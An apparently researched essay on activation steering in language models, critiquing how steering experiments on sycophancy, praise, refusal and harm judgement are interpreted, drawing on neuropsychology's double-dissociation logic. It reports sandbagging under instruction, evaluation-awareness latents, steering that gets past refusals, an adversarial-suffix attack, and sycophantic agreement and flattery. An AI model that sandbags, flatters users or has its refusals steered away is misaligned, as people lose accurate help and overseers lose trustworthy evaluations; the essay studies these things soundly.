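The second assumption may never hold exactly in a real model. Language models have many more output scores than hidden dimensions, so there need not be a null space. It is more realistic to assume that many directions have little effect.

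To test whether different directions can have the same effect, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then with each vector plus a perpendicular vector of the same length. Classifiers generally gave the two sets of outputs similar scores for the trait, though differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar kinds of prompt.

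However, adding the perpendicular vector did change the outputs. In Qwen, it changed the scores for the next token 85–105% as much as the original steering had, and in Llama, 54–84% as much. The added vectors were therefore not in the null space, and the experiment shows only that a trait score can stay similar while much else changes. Each combined vector also contained all of v (the cosine between them was 0.71), so the test doesn't show that the perpendicular part could steer the trait alone.

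The same researchers estimated how much of the space has no effect on the outputs. They found that Llama's hidden states varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions across 200 prompts. But 200 examples can never vary along more than 199 dimensions. The figure also doesn't measure the null space of J, because changing the hidden states along a direction in which they rarely vary may still strongly affect the outputs.

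Testing more kinds of prompts could remove some of the ambiguity. A vector has no effect on the scores across several prompts only if it lies in the null space for every one of them, so adding a prompt can shrink the set of such vectors but never enlarge it. In the example, suppose that on another kind of prompt the first score equals the first entry plus the third. Then (1, 0, 1) raises this score by 2 and (1, 0, −1) leaves it unchanged. More prompts don't help if the same direction has no effect on any of them. In the experiments, the trait scores stayed fairly similar on new topics and genres, but these cover only a small part of what a model can do.

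Hidden states may distinguish the two vectors even if the outputs can't. A researcher can check whether the third entry of the hidden state rises or falls when the concept is present in ordinary text. So non-identifiability mainly limits what steering alone can establish.

### Hundreds of perpendicular code vectors

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) gives an extreme example. G-W began with a vector that, when added at layer 8, made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. G-W then optimized a perpendicular vector to reproduce the resulting hidden states at layer 16 on a single prompt, which asked how to build a bomb. G-W repeated this many times, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the previous ones.

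The model's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and the search produced 1,558 vectors, after which the rest shrank to zero. G-W read the outputs and found that most vectors up to about the 800th made the model write code, including on other prompts. Later vectors mostly led to refusals or answers the model would normally withhold.

The result is possible even if the model has only one direction for code. Let g be that direction, and suppose that only the component along g matters. The cosines c₁, …, cₙ between g and any n perpendicular directions satisfy:

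c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ² ≤ 1

800 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, with g. Each would need to be about 28 times as long as a vector along g to have the same effect. The vectors G-W found were indeed long, at about 20 compared with 7 for the original. The ones G-W shortened to 7 stopped producing code. If the original and the longer vectors all worked equally well through g, the original's cosine with g was at most about 0.1.

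This account doesn't explain why the average of the first 20 vectors made the model refuse to answer. Averaging preserves the vectors' average component along g, so the result should also have produced code. Scaling the average back up restored the code, so the vector's total length seems to matter too, perhaps because later layers respond nonlinearly.

G-W considered two explanations without settling on either. The model may represent common features redundantly, or the search may have found unnatural vectors that happen to make the model write code. G-W suggested checking whether the vectors are strongly present in the hidden states when the model writes code normally. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* later cited the finding as a sign that models may encode similar behaviours in several independent ways. Without G-W's proposed check, the finding is better evidence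 about which vectors can make the model write code than about how the model represents code.

### Why one vector can move several behaviours

A proof by Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI helps explain why the difference in means is a coarse steering vector. Belrose considered the case where a researcher's labels may not match the concept the model uses. For example, the labels might mark honesty while the model relies on something correlated with it.

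Let δ be the difference in means, and let a linear predictor score each hidden state x as β·x + α. Belrose proved that if the predictor does better on the labels than any constant guess, then β·δ > 0. The proof assumes a convex loss, which covers most standard ways of scoring a classifier:

1. Suppose β·δ is zero or negative. The average score is then no higher for positive examples than for negative ones.
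2. Replacing every score with its group's average can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex.
3. Replacing both group averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this raises the positive group's score or leaves it unchanged, and does the reverse for the negative group.
4. Every example now has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess.

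Let δ be the difference between the mean hidden states of honest and dishonest examples. Adding δ to a hidden state raises the score of every linear predictor that beats a constant guess on the labels. Suppose honest examples average 2 higher than dishonest ones on an entry that encodes honesty and 1 higher on an entry that encodes confidence, so that δ = (2, 1). Predictors based on either entry beat a constant guess, and adding δ raises the scores of both predictors.

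Steering along (1, 0) would raise honesty alone. But if the model relies on a predictor with weights (−1, 3), which also beats a constant guess, this steering lowers the predictor's score. Belrose showed that the difference in means is the best choice in the worst case, when the researcher doesn't know which predictor the model uses. The tradeoff is that steering with it can also change other properties that correlate with the labels, so successful steering doesn't show which of these properties the vector tracks. The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the change in a linear score, not its size or its effect on behaviour.

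The same reasoning applies to the eleven refusal directions. The product β·δ is the difference between two average scores. Suppose the model computes a linear refusal score that, in all eleven datasets, is higher on average for the requests it should decline than for the benign ones. Then all eleven directions must raise that score, even if some of them are perpendicular.

### Random vectors also change behaviour

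Like ablation, steering needs a control, usually random vectors of the same length. Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering as a defence against an attack that adds optimized, apparently meaningless text to a harmful request. They used a vector half as long as a typical hidden state to steer the model away from the dangerous concepts the attack had activated, and scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

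| Model | No steering | Random directions | Chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

In Qwen, steering along the chosen directions produced a reduction of 0.448. Random directions, used as a control, produced a third of that, so part of the reduction wasn't specific to the chosen concepts. The attack text is probably fragile enough that many disturbances would weaken it. In Llama, random directions had almost no effect. Steering didn't increase refusals of benign requests, so a general rise in refusal is an unlikely explanation.

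As with ablation, random vectors can be too weak a control. Random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states are a stricter control, and directions for unrelated concepts are stricter still.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* shows why steering tests should include unrelated concepts. When Llama-3.3-70B was instructed to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with latents that seemed relevant, such as those for deception or awareness of being tested, recovered at most 25% of the lost accuracy, while a latent for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. Most of the largest effects still came from relevant latents and ones about multiple-choice answers, but the emoticon result shows that a single success is weak evidence of what a latent represents.

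The right control depends on the claim:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Steering along this direction changes the behaviour | Several random vectors of equal length |
| The effect is specific to this concept | Directions for unrelated concepts, built in the same way |
| Two directions have the same effect | Repeated estimates of one direction, on a test with room for differences |
| Two directions have different effects | Both directions on the same prompts, at matched strength |

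### What counts as a functional difference

Two directions differ in function if, at matched strength, they produce different outcomes on a task the researcher chose in advance. Choosing the task afterwards makes it easy to find a difference by chance. If two directions have identical effects, a researcher who compares them on 20 independent measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

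Researchers can match the strength of two directions by using a side-effect budget, as Sadeghi and Becker did, or by varying the strength and plotting one outcome against another. Suppose one direction raises refusals of harmful prompts by 10 points and of benign prompts by 5, and another raises them by 20 and 10. Halving the second direction's strength could make the two equivalent. A third direction that raises refusals of harmful prompts by 10 points but doesn't change refusals of benign prompts can't match the first at any strength, so it has a different function on this task.

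Directions that have similar effects on the refusal rate may differ in how they affect the wording of refusals. Khindkar and Povarova tested this in Gemma-2-9B with ten prompts about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which the model already declined to answer. They added the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts and counted words and phrases about danger, harm or illegality. The count rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of equal length gave 1.13–2.16. The model still declined more than 80% of the prompts.

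Khindkar and Povarova also ran the reverse test, adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful prompts. This raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random vector. They describe this effect as about ten times weaker than the first, but their figures show an absolute increase about a third as large and a greater relative increase, 13-fold compared with fourfold. The two word lists also differ in length and content, so the counts don't show which direction influences wording more.

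In another experiment, they raised the latents associated with each direction on the same 50 benign questions. The harmful-content latents caused 8 refusals and the self-reference latents caused 7, while random latents caused none in 150 trials. In the example replies, the harmful-content latents produced warnings about danger, while the self-reference latents produced remarks about being a language model. Steering the same prompts along both directions and counting both sets of phrases each time would measure this difference.

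## What follows when steering changes one behaviour and not another?

Suppose steering along one direction makes a model accept more of a user's false claims but doesn't make it flatter the user more. This could mean that the model handles agreement and flattery separately, but it doesn't prove it. Neuropsychologists have debated this kind of inference since the 1950s, because brain injuries often disrupt one ability and spare another.

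### Single and double dissociation

An intervention that changes one behaviour and not another produces a dissociation. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed patients with temporal lobe injuries, which impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. He argued that even if these patients can still tell things apart by touch, both abilities may depend on the temporal lobes, and sight may be more vulnerable to damage there. The psychologist Tim Shallice later gave a simpler example. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, the obvious explanation is that rare words are harder, not that the brain has a separate system for them.

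Teuber proposed looking for a second injury, in a different place, that impairs touch and spares sight. He called the combined result a double dissociation. It rules out the explanation that sight is just the harder task, because then damage shouldn't impair touch while sparing sight.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes how two patients changed theories of memory. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory. After brain surgery, HM could repeat six digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events, as if the surgery had removed something that only long-term memory needs. Patient KF had the reverse problem, recalling only the first of two digits but learning new material normally. Shallice first thought the case was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two patients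 suggested that information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons that mattered most for particular tasks in six models. Ablating language neurons reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Ablating neurons for physical reasoning led the models to wrong conclusions, which they still expressed in well-formed sentences.

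### One process can look like two

Shallice showed in 1988 that some apparent double dissociations can come from a single process. Suppose two patients have the following scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 10% | 30% |

If patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the reverse is true of patient B, both tasks could still depend on the same system, with mild damage in A and severe damage in B. This could happen if performance on task 1 holds up under mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Shallice called such results resource artefacts.

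If patient A does better than patient B on both tasks, a single system that is more damaged in B might explain the results. A stricter test requires A to beat B on one task and B to beat A on the other. A single system can't produce this crossover if more damage never improves performance, because the patient with less damage would do at least as well on both tasks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients who show the crossover. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

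Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that researchers should look instead for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks moves in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. A single process can't produce this pattern if performance on each task depends monotonically on that process, only rising or only falling as it strengthens.

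A reversed association doesn't show that two processes, p₁ and p₂, are independent. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) gives a counterexample, simplified here. Suppose the score on one task is p₁ + p₂, the score on the other is p₁, and p₂ always equals −p₁². As p₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, both scores rise. As it rises from 0.5 to 1, the first score falls and the second keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though p₁ determines p₂. The example also shows that a reversed association doesn't require each process to affect only one task, since p₁ affects both.

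### Dissociation without modules

Even a crossover can occur without a separate component for each task. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) studied a small neural network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections makes a first estimate of a word's meaning, and another refines it. Concrete words have more features of meaning in this network, so they benefit more from the refinement, while abstract words depend more on the first estimate.

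Removing 20% of the connections that make the first estimate mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the connections that refine it mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. This is a double dissociation, but both sets of connections process every word, and the network has no component dedicated to either kind.

Bullinaria accepts the result and mostly disputes whether the two sites should be called modules, since both contribute to each kind of word, but to different degrees. Bullinaria also warns that losing a few units in a small network can have large and erratic effects. In earlier simulations by Bullinaria and Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew.

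Chance can also produce dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to the extremes of normal variation in its performance. Researchers who steer language models face a similar risk if they try many layers and steering strengths and report only the clearest dissociation.

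Davies replies that a double dissociation is meant as evidence that favours some explanations over others, not as proof. Patient KF's case, for example, favoured theories with a second route to long-term memory. In steering, a double dissociation with a crossover is strong evidence against the theory that one signal drives both behaviours, but much weaker evidence for choosing between theories with two or more signals.

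Steering also differs from brain injury. Neuropsychologists usually assume that damage removes parts of the normal system without adding new ones. Steering adds a vector, so it may change behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. But researchers can steer the same model in both directions and repeat the test as often as they like, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that different patients' brains worked in the same way before their injuries.

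### Floor and ceiling effects

Floor and ceiling effects can make an intervention look selective, because steering can't reduce a behaviour that never occurs or increase one that always occurs.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with each of two opposite positions on 25 topics. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with both. Buchan then steered the model along the difference in means between disagreement and agreement to make it less sycophantic.

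Steering reduced the model's agreement with true factual statements by about 20%. It could hardly reduce agreement with the corresponding false statements, such as "the Earth is flat", because the model already agreed with those less than 6% of the time. A researcher who tested only the false statements might have concluded that steering didn't affect answers about facts.

Buchan also compared two sets of statements that the model agreed with at similar rates before steering. Steering reduced sycophantic agreement, which started at 93%, by 89%. It reduced agreement with true statements, which started at 96%, by only 14%. Buchan concludes that the gap doesn't come from a difference in how far the two rates could fall.

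That is correct, but rates near the ceiling can hide large differences in how firmly the model agrees. If a model agrees in all 20 trials, its true rate of agreement could be 97% or 99.99%. If steering lowered the log-odds of agreement, log(p/(1 − p)), by 5, the first rate would fall to about 18% and the second only to about 99%. The result may therefore be a single dissociation of the kind that worried Teuber, in which steering weakens one agreement signal and agreement with some statements is harder to shift. Buchan makes the related point that agreement with both sides of a topic may indicate shallow agreement rather than sycophancy.

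### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, carried out one of the most thorough tests of whether related behaviours are separate. They classified replies by whether the model repeated the user's claim and whether its answer was correct:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
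| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A model shows sycophantic agreement if, for example, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5. The questions came from one arithmetic dataset and eight factual ones. To avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim. The correct answer had to be the most likely one by a clear margin, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 attempts.

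The third behaviour was sycophantic praise. The researchers added compliments to some replies, whether or not the answer was correct. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user brilliant for a simple sum would clearly be excessive. They also included similarly structured remarks that weren't flattering, such as calling a question passable.

They computed a difference in means for each behaviour at every layer, using the hidden state at the end of the reply, and combined the directions from all nine datasets by taking their main shared component. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2–10. The cosine began to fall around layer 10, reached 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. They found the same general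 pattern in the individual datasets and in four other models.

The directions' ability to classify replies changed in a similar way. In early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, they almost always separated agreement from disagreement but barely distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement. They correctly identified 58% of sycophantic agreements and 49% of genuine ones. In late layers, these figures rose to 93% and 94%.

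### Steering the three behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues recognize that different directions may not have different functions, so they steered along each one. They measured the change in the target behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two, both in percentage points, and defined selectivity as:

selectivity = target effect / max(1, largest other effect)

Selectivity is the target effect divided by the side effect. Side effects below one point are counted as one point, so that a tiny side effect doesn't produce a huge ratio. A target effect of 3 points with a side effect of 0.1 therefore has a selectivity of 3, not 30. A layer counted as selective if its target effect was at least 3 points and its selectivity was at least 3.

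The table shows averages over all the layers of each model:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Target effect | Largest other effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
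| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

The target effect is much larger than the side effect in every row, though the side effect for praise in Llama is almost 8 points. The effects are averaged over all layers, so they are unlikely to result from a lucky choice of layer.

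These results are good evidence that praise is separate from sycophantic agreement. The researchers steered both behaviours upwards, and both had room to increase. Steering along the praise direction increased praise, and steering along the sycophantic agreement direction increased sycophantic agreement. A single process can't easily explain this crossover, because if both behaviours came from one tendency to please the user, each direction should have increased both.

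One weakness is that the researchers measured praise in a separate test. The model completed the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier rated how flattering the result was. This test wouldn't detect a link that appears only within a single reply, such as a tendency to flatter users mainly when agreeing with them.

In a later paper, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that, without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies to chemistry questions. They also note that a model can praise a user excessively while disagreeing. The difference in rates alone doesn't show that praise and agreement are distinct, because agreement might vary between subjects in the same way.

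### What the baselines hide

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker. Half of the users' claims were correct, and the model knew all the answers, so without steering it agreed with nearly all the correct claims and almost none of the wrong ones. Genuine agreement therefore started near 50% of all replies, its maximum, and sycophantic agreement near 0%, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards.

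A single agreement signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose every claim has a score and the model agrees if the score is above zero. The scores of correct claims are spread evenly from 2 to 8, and those of wrong claims from −8 to −2. Steering adds the same number to every score:

| Added to every score | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
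| +5 | 50% | 25% |

Raising the signal changes only sycophantic agreement, and lowering it changes only genuine agreement. There is no crossover, although the pattern looks like a double dissociation. The model in the last row shows at least as much of both behaviours as the model in the first row, just as patient A did better than patient B on both tasks. The main steering experiment has the same structure, so it can't rule out a single agreement signal.

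### Removing a behaviour's subspace

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the hidden states and tested whether the other behaviours could still be detected. In Qwen3-30B, removing the sycophantic agreement subspace reduced the AUROC for sycophantic agreement to 0.44–0.55, about chance. In later layers, the AUROCs for genuine agreement and praise barely changed. In early layers, removing the subspace for either kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect.

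This test adds less evidence than it seems to, because its results largely follow from the cosines. After removing a subspace that contains the behaviour's original direction, the researchers scored the states with that same direction, so the scores had to be close to zero for every example. Directions nearly perpendicular to the subspace had to give nearly the same readings as before. The researchers also measured the states at the layer where they removed the subspace, so the test doesn't establish representational independence, which requires the readings to stay the same in later layers too.

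The researchers also steered each behaviour after removing the subspaces of the other two. Steering remained selective, so the effects don't depend on the components the directions share.

### Tests on other benchmarks

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 questions from SycophancyEval, based on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In one example, a user asks what lies beneath Denver's airport and suggests a secret military base. The researchers didn't check whether the model knew the answers, so the baselines were different, and they steered in both directions:

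| Steering | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |

The effects are small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment. But this test is more informative, because agreement with false claims could rise or fall. It also shows a crossover, in which steering towards sycophantic agreement produced more agreement with false claims than steering towards genuine agreement did (52.7% against 50.7%), and less agreement with true ones (6.3% against 9.1%).

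The first of those gaps is only 2 points, about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples of 2,451 answers. The real uncertainty may be smaller because both runs used the same questions. Still, the crossover depends on this gap, so repeating the test with more questions would be worthwhile.

The published selectivities are 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. All the side effects were below one point, so these figures equal the largest target effects. The effect on genuine agreement is slightly below the researchers' own standard of 3 points.

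Percentage points are also a poor way to compare behaviours with such different baselines, because a given change in log-odds moves a rate of 6% much less than a rate of 50%. In log-odds, steering away from sycophantic agreement changed agreement with false claims by 0.18 and with true claims by 0.03. Steering towards genuine agreement changed agreement with true claims by 0.42 and with false claims by 0.04. On this scale, the genuine agreement direction is more selective.

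SYCON-Bench tests whether a model gives in when a user repeats a false belief over several turns. For this test, the researchers computed new directions from labelled replies in the benchmark. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in an average of 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. Neither direction affected praise.

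The separation may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, and found that some models represent the two in a more unified way than others.

### Two signals could produce both directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement have separate representations that researchers can steer independently. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows that two more general signals could explain the same results. One signal, a, represents whether the reply agrees with the user. The other, s, represents whether the answer is correct and is perpendicular to a. If m is the average hidden state, the four kinds of reply have these states:

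| Reply | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | m + a + s |
| Sycophantic agreement | m + a − s |
| Correct disagreement | m − a + s |
| Incorrect disagreement | m − a − s |

The direction for sycophantic agreement is its average state minus the average of all the other replies. If the four groups are equally large, the other three average m + (s − a)/3, so the difference is:

(a − s) − (s − a)/3 = (4/3)(a − s)

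The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3)(a + s). Since a and s are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is:

cosine = (‖a‖² − ‖s‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖s‖²)

The cosine is close to 1 if the correctness signal is weak and zero if the two signals are equal in size. A cosine of 0.99 means that s is about 7% as long as a, and a cosine of 0.07 means that s is about 93% as long. The two directions could therefore diverge entirely because the correctness signal grows stronger from layer to layer. This would also explain why early layers distinguish agreement from disagreement but not sycophantic from genuine agreement.

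Some independent evidence suggests that models have two such signals. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that the directions for agreement with opinions and for factual correctness were close to perpendicular, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. Many attention heads, the units within an attention block, wrote to both directions. Disabling those heads might therefore disrupt both signals, even though researchers could steer each signal separately.

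### Why steering would look selective

The two signals can also explain the steering results. Suppose the agreement signal has strength A and the correctness signal has strength S. The agreement signal always favours repeating the user's claim. The correctness signal favours repeating a correct claim and opposes repeating a wrong one. The total support for repeating the claim is then A + S if the claim is correct and A − S if it is wrong, and the model agrees if the total is positive.

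Let A start at 1 and S at 3, and let a and s be equal in size:

| Steering | A | S | Correct claim (A + S) | Wrong claim (A − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4, agrees | −2, disagrees |
| 3 units along a − s | 4 | 0 | 4, agrees | 4, agrees |
| −3 units along a + s | −2 | 0 | −2, disagrees | −2, disagrees |

Steering along a − s strengthens agreement and weakens correctness by the same amount. These changes cancel for correct claims and add for wrong ones, so only sycophantic agreement increases. Steering against a + s weakens both signals, which lowers the total for correct claims and leaves the total for wrong ones unchanged.

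This cancellation doesn't depend on floor or ceiling effects, so it is also compatible with the crossover on SycophancyEval. It requires the signals to be roughly equal in size, which fits the finding that selective effects first appeared around layer 20, where the two directions had diverged. In early layers, where s is much smaller than a, steering along either direction would mostly change agreement in general. If the signals were equal, removing a − s would also leave the reading along a + s intact, as in the subspace test.

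The results for the two kinds of agreement thus support at least two dimensions, and praise probably requires another. They don't show that the model has a dedicated feature for each behaviour the researchers named.

### Steering the two signals separately

Researchers could decide between these explanations by steering a and s separately, but they would need new data to obtain the two directions. Adding and subtracting the existing directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement wouldn't distinguish the explanations. If steering effects add up, the sum of two dedicated features would increase both kinds of agreement, and their difference would increase one and reduce the other. A general agreement signal and a correctness signal, respectively, would have the same effects.

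The agreement direction could come from matters of taste, where no answer is correct. The correctness direction could come from true and false answers to questions in which the user makes no claim. Researchers could then steer along each one and measure log-odds, so that floor and ceiling effects matter less. With two general signals of equal size, the results should be:

| Steering | Agreement with correct claims | Agreement with wrong claims | Accuracy when the user makes no claim |
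|---|---|---|---|
| Towards agreement | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
| Towards correctness | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |

The last column is the most useful. If the direction for sycophantic agreement is a − s, steering along it should make the model less accurate even on questions where there is no one to agree with. A feature dedicated to sycophantic agreement should have no effect on those questions.

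Buchan's experiment resembles the first row in reverse. Steering away from agreement reduced agreement on matters of taste and agreement with true statements, as expected if the direction tracks agreement in general. At the layer where Buchan steered, the hidden states for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with true statements lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering direction had equally large components in both, which also fits a general agreement signal. However, agreement with false statements was already too rare to fall much, and Buchan didn't steer along a correctness direction or test questions without a user's claim.

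## Are refusal and the judgement of harm separate?

Chat models mostly refuse the requests they judge harmful. If a researcher takes the difference in mean activations between harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, the harmfulness and refusal labels agree on every example. The resulting direction could therefore track harmfulness, refusal or both, which is another case of aliasing. Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and other researchers have since measured activations along it to detect harm.

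### Four groups of requests

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the two exceptional groups: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They used plainly worded requests and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The researchers recorded hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because a chat model's prompt has a few template tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

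At each token, they located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of answered harmless ones. They then checked which cluster each exceptional group was closer to:

| Exceptional group | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

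The hidden states therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misjudge the exceptional requests, in which case the states at the end of the prompt could still group by the model's own judgement of harmfulness.

Other evidence makes it less likely that the grouping at the end of the request reflects wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested probes on harmful and benign prompts from XSTest with matched wording. A classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, while harm probes still separated the prompts. That test doesn't distinguish harm from refusal, though, because a model will usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the benign ones.

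### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. They report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests. This would happen if both directions tracked refusal, but also if one tracked harmfulness and adding it made the model judge the request harmful and therefore refuse.

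The reply-inversion task is designed to separate these explanations. The prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Models normally respond to a harmful request with words of refusal, but here the correct answer is a word of agreement.

| Request | Direction added | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
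|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No | Mostly still No |
| Make a bomb | Reversed harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | Certainly | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing. Adding it changed the answer from "No" to a word that a refusing model would be unlikely to use. If the direction only promoted refusal, the answer should have stayed "No".

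Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but the cake result is weak evidence for this. The answer was already "No", so pushing the model further towards "No" couldn't change it. The bomb result is more informative, because the refusal direction had the opposite effect to what we would expect from a harmfulness direction. But the judgement could still have changed without affecting the answer.

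To see how, let J be the strength of the model's judgement that a request is harmful and W the strength of a push towards the word "No". Suppose the model answers "Certainly" if J − W is positive, and that adding the refusal direction raises W by 8 and J by 4:

| Request | Steering | J | W | J − W | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | −3 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | 8 | −7 | No |
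| Harmful | None | 3 | 0 | 3 | Certainly |
| Harmful | Refusal | 7 | 8 | −1 | No |

These answers match the published ones, although steering has changed the judgement of the harmless request from negative to positive.

A researcher could remove W by also running the task with the meanings of the two words swapped and averaging the results. Support for the answer that means "harmful" is J − W in the original version and J + W in the swapped one, so the average is J. Using arbitrary letters whose meaning changes on every trial, as in the ally and rival game, would also remove W. The test also needs random vectors as a control, because with only two permitted answers, a disturbance that stops the model from giving one answer is likely to make it give the other.

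### Declining, or saying "No"?

A reader raised a related objection in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The "refusal rate" in the reply-inversion task is the rate at which the model answers "No", but a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The reader argued that the result might therefore undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

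The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They explained that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, which is to elicit tokens that mean refusal. They hypothesize that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by using such tokens, so the effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. When the reader asked what would happen if the prompt didn't require "No" or "Certainly", the researchers replied that the model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

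Making opening words such as "Sorry" more likely may be enough to cause a refusal, because a reply that starts this way usually goes on to decline. The direction's effect on ordinary requests therefore doesn't show whether it represents the act of refusing or the words. The act and the words can be separated to some extent. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated latents for harmful content at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, third-person warnings that the request was dangerous replaced first-person refusals.

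### Different constructs or different tokens?

The two directions also come from different tokens. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same approach and computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so the two calculations differ only in the token used.

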